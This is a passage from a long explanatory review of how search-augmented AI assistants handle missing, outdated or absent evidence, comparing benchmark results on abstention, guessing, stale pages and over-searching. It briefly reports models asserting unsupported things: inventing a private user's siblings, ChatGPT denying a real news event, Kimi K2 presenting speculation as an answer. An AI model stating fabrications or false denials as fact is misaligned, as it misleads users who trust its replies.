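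All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They have released every reply and grading vote, and their own product didn't come first on their main score. They instructed OpenAI's and Google's systems to rely on the documents and gave them wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product didn't get this instruction because its platform doesn't accept one with each request, so its abstention rate isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The difference makes Gemini's result more striking, because Gemini answered 53 of 54 canaries even though it had wording for declining.

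With only 18 canaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 9.0% to 28.7% for CustomGPT.ai, 13.2% to 34.9% for OpenAI and 90.2% to 99.7% for Gemini. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 54 trials repeat the same 18 questions. The difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI could be due to chance, but Gemini's result very likely isn't. That result applies only to the configuration tested, a lighter Gemini model with reasoning at its lowest setting. Google has since released Gemini 4.

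### Is a correct answer from memory a failure?

All 74 canary answers count as violations for do Rosario and colleagues, including the 45 that were correct. Their main score uses the penalty rule described earlier, which takes off four points for a wrong answer. A correct answer to a canary also gets −4 instead of 1.

Averaged over 3,000 answers, this lowers Gemini's score by 33 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.055 and OpenAI's by 6 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.010. The published scores are 0.862 for OpenAI and 0.793 for Gemini, a gap of 0.069. If correct answers from memory earned credit, the scores would be 0.872 and 0.848, and the gap would shrink to 0.024. OpenAI would still lead, but about two-thirds of its published lead comes from counting correct answers from memory as failures.

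The argument for that view is that a company that installs an assistant over its own documents expects it to "answer from my documents or say you cannot", as Do Rosario and colleagues put it. Employees will assume that the company's records support the assistant's replies. Chen, Hua and Xiao's objection to rewarding answers from memory in training, described earlier, also supports this view.

Others think memory helps make an assistant useful. Joren and colleagues' ideal assistant answers whenever the retrieved passages and its memory together are enough. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that knowledge also improves the search itself. For example, a model that doesn't recognise an acronym will struggle to write a good query.

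An assistant that defers too readily to its passages can lose answers it already had. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions that require several linked facts, measures this loss as follows:

suppression rate = questions right from memory but wrong after searching / questions right from memory

Some models often gave up correct answers for misleading passages, while others rarely did and could ignore irrelevant text. This supports using memory as a check on bad search results, but it doesn't justify presenting unsupported answers as if the assistant had looked them up. The assistant could avoid that by labeling such answers as general knowledge.

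Labeling an answer as coming from memory works well for public facts. If the search for Bong's birth year fails, an assistant restricted to its documents will correctly reply that they don't give the date, but the user then has to look elsewhere for a fact the model could have supplied. An assistant that replies "1969, from general knowledge; the search didn't confirm it" gives the user the year and a reason to check it. Birth years don't change, so the model's answer is unlikely to be out of date. The case for withholding the year is stronger in a company knowledge base, where staff may copy it into a report and leave out the label.

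General knowledge can't fill gaps in a private record. *MemGuard* (2026) is about assistants that store facts from a user's earlier conversations. In one of its examples, the search of those conversations returns nothing, and the model states that the user has two siblings. The model could not have learned this about a private person in training, so adding "from general knowledge" would make the reply worse by making a guess seem more reliable. The only honest reply is that there is no record of any siblings.

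Joren and colleagues' standard leads to the same conclusion here, because the passages and memory together don't contain the answer. So the two sides agree about private records, although they disagree about public facts. Many questions fall between these two categories. If an employee asks how much notice a supplier contract requires, the assistant may be able to say from memory that 30 days is common. That is useful background as long as the assistant also says it didn't find the contract, but giving 30 days as the contract's term would be a serious error.

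Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines to answer will fabricate answers about contracts and medical records, but they tested only public facts and present this as a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Sethi and colleagues' test with invented accounts, where Gemini 2.5 Flash usually reported empty results honestly. That test used a different model, and the search tool returned no passages that might have prompted an invented answer. Still, it suggests that a model can answer public questions freely from memory and usually decline to answer about a record it has never seen. A builder can't assume that canary results on public facts predict how often a product will invent private ones, and should also test with questions about records missing from the company's own data.

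### How often current models guess

Labelled answers from memory are only as good as the model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this ability with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues explain that models receive no documents or tools, including search, and are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions and still excludes tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

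The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The rate leaves out the questions the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

Rates vary widely among leading models. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

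The firm also publishes each model's accuracy or net score. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds figures for Claude Fable 5.1. Together, these numbers give an approximate breakdown for four models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
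|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but also guessed the most. About 25% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 4% for Argon. Argon made fewer errors because it declined far more questions, and it gave 20 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable. Whether Fable's extra correct answers are worth the errors depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Carbon gave ten more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon and only about three more wrong ones, so a model can have broad knowledge and still guess rarely.

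These rates are comparable only within one version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the same model that scored 4% a month later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%, so the revision affected models unevenly.

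The rates also don't show how often a search-augmented assistant answers without support. A search can prevent a guess by supplying the missing fact, but Joren and colleagues' results suggest that off-target passages can also make one more likely. The canary study and AA-Omniscience tested different generations of Gemini, so a builder can't infer from Argon's 4% whether Argon would decline the canaries that Gemini 3 Flash answered.

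A low guessing rate is also useful in a system that can search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with modest knowledge and a good sense of its limits may suit such a system well, because it can recognise when it lacks an answer and send the question to a tool. A model that overestimates its memory may skip a search it needs.

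## When the results or the model's knowledge are out of date

Some facts change after someone writes a page or trains a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. Harris's Wikipedia article listed the player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and as the Boston Bruins by July 8, 2025. If a user asks on July 16, 2025 which team Harris plays for, an assistant can wrongly answer "Columbus" in three ways.

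| Case | What the model has | Why it answers "Columbus" | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an old page | The August 2024 article | The page supports it | A newer copy in the index |
| Old and new pages conflict | Both versions of the article | It picks the wrong one | A way to tell which version applies |
| No search | Memory from before the move | It remembers the old team | A search |

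The user sees the same wrong team in each case. In the first, the answer is supported by the retrieved passages, so checking it against them won't reveal the error. In the third, there are no passages, so better document handling makes no difference.

### How benchmarks test outdated pages

*FreshQA*, the test that Joren and colleagues used, comes from *FreshLLMs* (2023). It has 600 questions in four groups: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. Without search, larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones on the fast-changing group. But FreshQA records only the current answer, so it can't show whether a wrong answer came from an old page.

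For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, used software to find sentences that had changed, and trained a small model to discard edits that didn't alter a fact. A language model then turned each remaining change into a question with both answers. They also built a search engine that holds old and new versions of the articles.

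The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set has one passage with the current answer and two related passages without it. In the second set, an outdated passage replaces one of those two related passages.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
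|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Outdated passages did much more harm than merely related ones. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages, but they mostly admitted uncertainty when it returned neither the outdated nor the current version.

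For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which a web search returns either a mix of right and wrong answers or no right answer at all. The hardest set, Seal-0, contains only questions that several models failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with tools later answered 43.2% of these 111 questions correctly. That score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary searches, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

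On the larger set of 254 questions, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 45.9% of those with answers from before 2024, but only 14.5% of those with answers from 2025. Adding search results lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) isolated this kind of loss. The researchers collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the 2024 US Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine. They measured how often one outdated document made the model lose a correct answer it already had. This is the suppression rate described earlier, applied to outdated documents.

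In one comparison, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model when the prompt only included the document. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Builders who want grounded answers give much the same instruction. It prevents unsupported answers from memory, but it can also make an old page more harmful. Newer models are vulnerable too. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, apparently when the prompt included this instruction.

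Such tests work only if nothing except the date reveals a document's age. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing labels such as "outdated" from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of comparison systems by up to 14 percentage points. To avoid such clues, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) generates its old documents under instructions that ban words like "previously" and require each text to read as if it were current on its date.

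### Dates, recency ranking and expiry rules

Showing the model each document's date is the simplest remedy, but the model also needs to know whether anything has changed since the document was written. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

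The date a web crawler collected a page can mislead a model about which version is newer. A crawler may collect an old copy of Harris's article today after collecting the new one yesterday. Oh and colleagues gave models both versions of Wikipedia pages, each with its true revision date, and swapped only the collection dates. Assigning the question's date to the old version instead of the new one cut accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. The effect was small for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the problem mainly concerns builders who use smaller models. They can avoid it by leaving collection dates out of the prompt.

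A second remedy is to rank newer pages higher. In HoH, the search engine's top five results initially included an outdated page for 88.4% of questions. Lowering the scores of older pages cut this to 49.5%, but it also cut the share of questions for which the top five included a page with the current answer, from 87.1% to 70.2%. Putting the newest passage first in the prompt wasn't reliable either. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B did better with the newest first (90.1% correct against 75.1%), but Qwen2.5-7B did worse (42.1% against 70.0%).

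Rerankers have the same difficulty. *FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) tested 19 of them on questions about current facts, each paired with one up-to-date Wikipedia passage and 50 others, all timestamped. Of the passages the rerankers wrongly placed above the up-to-date one, 85% to 98% were outdated, although that share depends partly on how many of the 50 were outdated. One method designed to favour recent passages raised a standard ranking score from 62 to 78 on changing facts but lowered it from 61 to 40 on facts that don't change. A carefully chosen instruction to the reranker avoided most of this trade-off, scoring 78 on changing facts and 61 on unchanging ones.

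Recency ranking also fails when a new page repeats old information. Suppose a fan site publishes a season preview on July 15, 2025 and copies Harris's team from last year's roster. The preview is a week newer than the corrected Wikipedia article, so a ranker that favours recent pages will place it higher. HoH doesn't test this, because its outdated pages are old versions of the same articles.

Copies also crowd out the original source. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests search agents on claims that other pages repeat but the primary source contradicts. The agents reached the primary source in 53% to 72% of runs when the collection held one copy of the claim, but in only 20% to 31% when it held eight, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. Agents accepted the claim in 70% to 85% of cases when they missed the primary source, and in 25% to 34% when they found it. If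 ten sites copy the old roster, a model that counts agreeing sources will become more confident in "Columbus".

The third remedy is an expiry rule. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* drops any stored fact that a later one has replaced, before the model sees it. The model then doesn't have to choose between Columbus and Boston, but the software must recognise that both statements concern the same thing and determine which is newer. If it goes by the order in which documents arrived, an old page that arrives late can displace a new one. The rule also can't help when the index holds only the August 2024 article, because nothing there has replaced it. A fixed time limit would catch that case, but it would also remove old pages that are still correct.

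Even a clear expiry notice may not prevent dishonest replies. In a test by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave such replies about expired values.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

News is a hard test because the answer may have appeared online only hours earlier. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions about the top stories from each of six BBC services, for a total of 2,100 over the two weeks. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation.

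Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69.0%. Without search, accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models could evidently infer many answers from background knowledge.

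The answer options made the test easier. When the researchers removed them from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish. Every model did worst in Hindi. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often retrieved English pages with different details. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. Across the Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, and BBC Hindi carried more local stories, which the models found harder in every language. Both factors may have widened the gap.

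Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing sufficiently relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model found the answer but gave it in an unusable form |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the source |
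| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model lost a qualifier such as "proposed" |

The first two causes, both related to retrieval, account for 71.5% of the errors. Outdated information is a small, separate category, but Suzgun and colleagues think it also causes some of the source divergence, such as when a model mistakes a publication date for the date of an event.

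The categories are approximate, since the three judges agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors. Some errors labelled "source divergence" may also be disagreements between sources rather than mistakes, because the test marks answers against the BBC's figure. Many chatbots may have had no access to the BBC's reporting, since the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers. Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers.

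### Questions with a false premise

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in each of 100 US and Canada questions so that the premise was false. One story described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked about the make-up of the six survivors and included the description of the dead as an option. All the altered questions had a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer", and accuracy measures how often a model chose it. The researchers also checked separately whether the model pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

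| Model | Correct final answer | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On normal questions from the same days, all four had scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in detection and second in accuracy, while Grok 4 ranked first in accuracy and third in detection. The rankings can differ because the two columns measure different steps. A model can detect that a question is wrong and still choose one of the listed answers, as Gemini must have done on at least 25 of the 100 questions and Claude on at least 32. A model can also reach the right option without detecting the trick, which Grok did at least 11 times. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to Grok's search, which often found the true facts regardless of the question's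 wording. If those facts matched none of the five answers, "insufficient information" was the natural choice.

Noticing the false detail may matter more to a user than the final choice. A reply that points out the mistake about the survivors is useful even if it then picks the wrong option, while Grok's correct choice may leave the user believing the false detail. The result comes from four models and English questions from four days, so it shows that a model can do one without the other, but not how often this happens.

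### When the assistant never searches

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press had published a report by 8:35 a.m. Eastern Time (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Shortly before 9 a.m., WIRED asked several chatbots about the attack, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also denied it. Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake.

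WIRED said such errors were expected because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the first failure came from the decision about whether to search, because OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

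Searching takes time and money, so chatbots use automated routing to decide which questions need it, and companies don't disclose how this works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. The Tow Center argues that a company has sold a defective product if it advertises live search and then fails to use it on a plain question about current events. One question to a few chatbots can't show how common the failure is, but larger studies show that the decision to search varies widely.

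In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Part of the variation comes from the companies' instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That was still far more than GPT-5.3's 140, so the model's own tendency mattered more than the instructions.

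More searching didn't always produce better answers. On the prompts where each model chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3's average factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude may have been searching on many questions it could answer without it.

For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about well-known facts and 200 about news that, as far as they knew, was published after the models' training ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mistral Small's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches and a software error kept those instructions from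 GPT-5 mini.

Wording also affected whether the models searched. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as "recent" or a year. The two better models scored 0.83 to 0.85 with a cue but 0.57 to 0.58 without one, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and answering correctly and penalises failing to search. "Which team does Jordan Harris play for?" has no such cue. A user could add "as of today", but most people won't know they need to.

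### From "no report found" to "it did not happen"

ChatGPT and Perplexity both treated the absence of a report as evidence that no attack had occurred. ChatGPT denied that there had been one, when it could have replied that it had no information. Perplexity called the premise "not supported by credible reporting" and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

How much an empty search shows depends on how likely the search was to find a real event. Let p be the probability of the event before searching, and m the chance that the search misses it if it happened. If the search never returns a false report, then:

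P(event, given that the search found nothing) = p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before searching, that an event has happened. If the search misses 30% of such events, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. If it misses only 1%, the probability falls to about 1%. But if the assistant never searched, or searched only pages from before the event, the miss rate is 100% and the probability stays at 50%. Likewise, an event's absence from training data that ends in 2024 is no evidence about whether it happened in 2026. Even a live search misses many events in the first minutes after they happen, before search engines have indexed the reports.

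*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule for written records. Absence justifies a "no" only if the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The answer is no if the official index of all papers lists no such title. But the answer is unknown if the search covered only the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of just the main track, and found no such title.

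Three smaller models were given pairs of sources that listed the same facts but differed in coverage. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly concluded "no" in 40.8% of the cases where the answer was unknown, Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 12.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. When the models were told to answer "unknown" if in doubt, Qwen withheld 30.6% of the justified "no" answers, compared with 13.2% under the rule alone.

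The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. Haiku identified 13.1% of these cases without guidance and 27.9% when given the rule. Search results are usually like this, because a top-k list doesn't show what it leaves out. The same mistake probably explains many of the false negatives in Li and colleagues' tests, where models answered that no matching people existed after a filter had failed.

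*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label each required piece of evidence as found, empty, failed or stale before the model writes its answer. Under this scheme, the system must never turn an empty or failed lookup into "false" or "zero" by default, and an empty result counts as a "no" only if the builder has decided that the source's coverage is good enough. For a company's own records, a builder can often list the places to check. *GroundEval* (2026) tests agents on questions such as whether anyone wrote a postmortem (a review of what went wrong) for a particular support case. An agent that correctly answers "no" still fails if it didn't look in the places where the postmortem would have been.

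## When the assistant keeps searching

When a search returns poor results, a search agent can rephrase its query and search again until it answers, declines to answer, or reaches the search limit set by its software.

### When another query helps

Follow-up searches often find what the first one missed. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), an agent answered 120 history questions, and for 18 of them it found the right document only after the first round of searching. In one case, the agent's third search returned an uninformative part of the right document. The agent then put the date back into its query, and the fourth search returned the part it needed.

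*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares agents with people searching the same document collections. People found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time, and the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, did so about 70% of the time. After a first miss, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to find the document in more than 90% of cases, while weaker models rarely did. Gemini therefore found the right document for roughly 97% of questions (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9).

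Systems that changed their queries more also tended to be more accurate. A near-copy of a failed query mostly returns the same passages. Across 26,482 runs by one agent, *ITER* (2026) found that the number of new results in the top ten fell from ten on the first search to 7.6 on the second, 6.6 on the third and an average of 3.9 from the eighth onwards. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that some agents tend to alternate between rewriting a query substantially and resubmitting an earlier one.

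The gain also depends on the task. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents look for papers that could inspire new research. The first search supplied about two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent ever saw, and follow-up searches added few. About half of the relevant papers never appeared in the results.

In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should search more before declining to answer. They call abstention "not desirable" when an agent could make further tool calls, and count it as a failure. Their system, SLIM, shows the model snippets, lets it open only the promising pages, and periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of context space. They tested it with OpenAI's o3, now an old model, on 300 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that all have answers on the web.

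SLIM answered 56.0% of questions correctly, declined 27.7%, and got about 16% wrong. Search-o1, an earlier system run at a similar cost, answered 48.3% correctly, declined 4.3%, and got about 47% wrong. So the abstentions that Yen and colleagues count against SLIM may be one of its strengths. More searching wouldn't have fixed all of SLIM's failures, because in 30.7% of runs its searches had turned up a page with the right answer and it didn't use it.

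Their view suits BrowseComp, where persistence can always pay off in principle. An agent answering real users doesn't know whether an answer exists.

### When to stop

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the index holds the answer, and that each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the index holds the answer drops to 29%, and the second search has a 17% chance of success. The third has about 8% and the fourth less than 4%. If an answer is worth 20 times the resources a search uses, another search is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 5%, so the assistant should stop after three failures. In practice the chances probably fall faster, because rephrased queries overlap.

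*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that has asked a person for help and can keep searching while it waits. Another search is worthwhile if:

cost of one search < q(k) · (η + w/a)

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the fee for using the person's answer, w is the penalty for waiting one period, and 1/a is the expected number of periods before the person is free. In the paper's example, the agent stops after five failed searches.

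Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that most agents don't stop this way. They gave agents two-step questions from HotpotQA and a budget of eight actions, and controlled whether the search tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one to three failures, or broke down partway. Each failed search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question.

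When the researchers asked the agents about each result separately, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but they kept using the tool. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the software made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

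Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped searching, but mostly didn't make them base that decision on the evidence. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their tool calls on a failing source, without improving accuracy. A written rule to answer after five useless results worked only partly, as did stating a price for each call. The three small models that saw a running count of useless results didn't stop in response to it.

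The researchers then had the software enforce the rule. Haiku's average success across the tool conditions rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly followed the evidence unprompted, rose from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, a gain that was not statistically significant. The rule did little harm when the tool recovered within three failures, but it can end the search just before a later recovery. A simple check of how many words each result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's judgment.

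Only correct answers counted as successes in this experiment, so it doesn't show that an agent should answer from memory once it stops searching. A builder who wants grounded answers could use the same trigger to make the agent decline. Training may partly explain why agents keep searching. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents with a reward only for matching the right answer, so reporting that nothing turned up gets no more reward than a wrong guess.

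### Questions that no search can answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested how search affects the way models handle unanswerable questions. They built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar wording and length, so that style wouldn't reveal which was which.

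They then ran nine models with and without search. The models could make up to ten Wikipedia searches, each returning three passages. Asking for clarification or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining.

| Cause | Questions | Unanswerable example | Correct answers, without and with search | Correct abstentions, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 292 | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 40.7%, 60.2% | 65.0%, 60.4% |
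| False premise | 384 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8%, 65.3% | 69.6%, 60.7% |
| Underspecified | 512 | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8%, 80.6% | 27.7%, 22.0% |
| Average | 1,188 | | 55.5%, 68.8% | 54.7%, 47.7% |

Search raised correct answers by 13.3 percentage points and lowered correct abstentions by 7.0 points. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are the same changes relative to starting rates of 55.5% and 54.7%.

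One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the loss. Its correct abstentions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Among those eight, search made almost no difference when the answer was unknown, and lowered correct abstentions by about four points on each of the other two kinds of question. All nine models, which include GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, are now old. The evidence that search itself discourages abstention is therefore weaker than the overall drop suggests.

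Searching can make an answer worse. In one case, Kimi K2 replied without search that nobody has ever verified a location for Atlantis. After one search, it presented speculation from the results as an answer, giving the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania that it called the most promising site.

More reasoning didn't help o4-mini. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased correct answers from 74.1% to 74.6% and reduced correct abstentions from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. Raising its search limit had a larger effect. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with up to three searches, then fell to 60.1% with up to 19, while correct abstentions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

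Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended with the same questions. The model abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. A user who has had several good answers may therefore be more likely to get a bad answer to an unanswerable question, although the researchers tested this on only one model.

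### Passages that say the answer is unknown

A search can help a model abstain if it returns a passage saying that nobody knows the answer or that the question is based on a mistake. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues used a language model to label such passages in the search results for unanswerable questions. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of these questions when every passage had this label and on 16% to 20% when none did.

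Such passages make up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions. People write about what they know, so a search for an unknown fact mostly finds related facts and guesses.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because questions that come with such passages may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. For example, a model probably already knows about an open problem famous enough to have an article describing it as unsolved. The researchers also tested the effect directly by adding ten artificial passages to the index for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstentions rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked the new passages too low. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised abstentions to 60.2% and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points.

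### What each correct response costs

To compare the cost of searching with its benefit, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues define tokens per correct response:

tokens per correct response = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. A correct response is either a right answer or an appropriate abstention.

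Suppose an assistant handles 100 questions, and for each it writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once. The total per question is 200 for writing, 300 for reading and 500 for the search, or 1,000. If 60 responses are correct, the measure is 100,000 / 60, or about 1,667 per correct response. A second search on every question, each adding 800 tokens of reading, raises the total to 1,700 per question. If the extra searches produce one more correct response, the measure rises to 170,000 / 61, or about 2,787.

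For o4-mini, the measure rose from 722 without search to 9,120 with a limit of 19 searches. These figures may understate the cost of searching. The paper's weight of 500 is based on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens.

### Flaws hidden in a chain of steps

OverSearchQA's flaws are visible in the question. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, hid similar flaws inside 889 questions of two to five steps. They took short unanswerable questions and attached further steps by following links between Wikipedia pages. The flaw could be in three places:

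- **Start (216 questions).** One question asks for the most valuable team in the league where Bo Jackson currently plays. Jackson retired in the 1990s.
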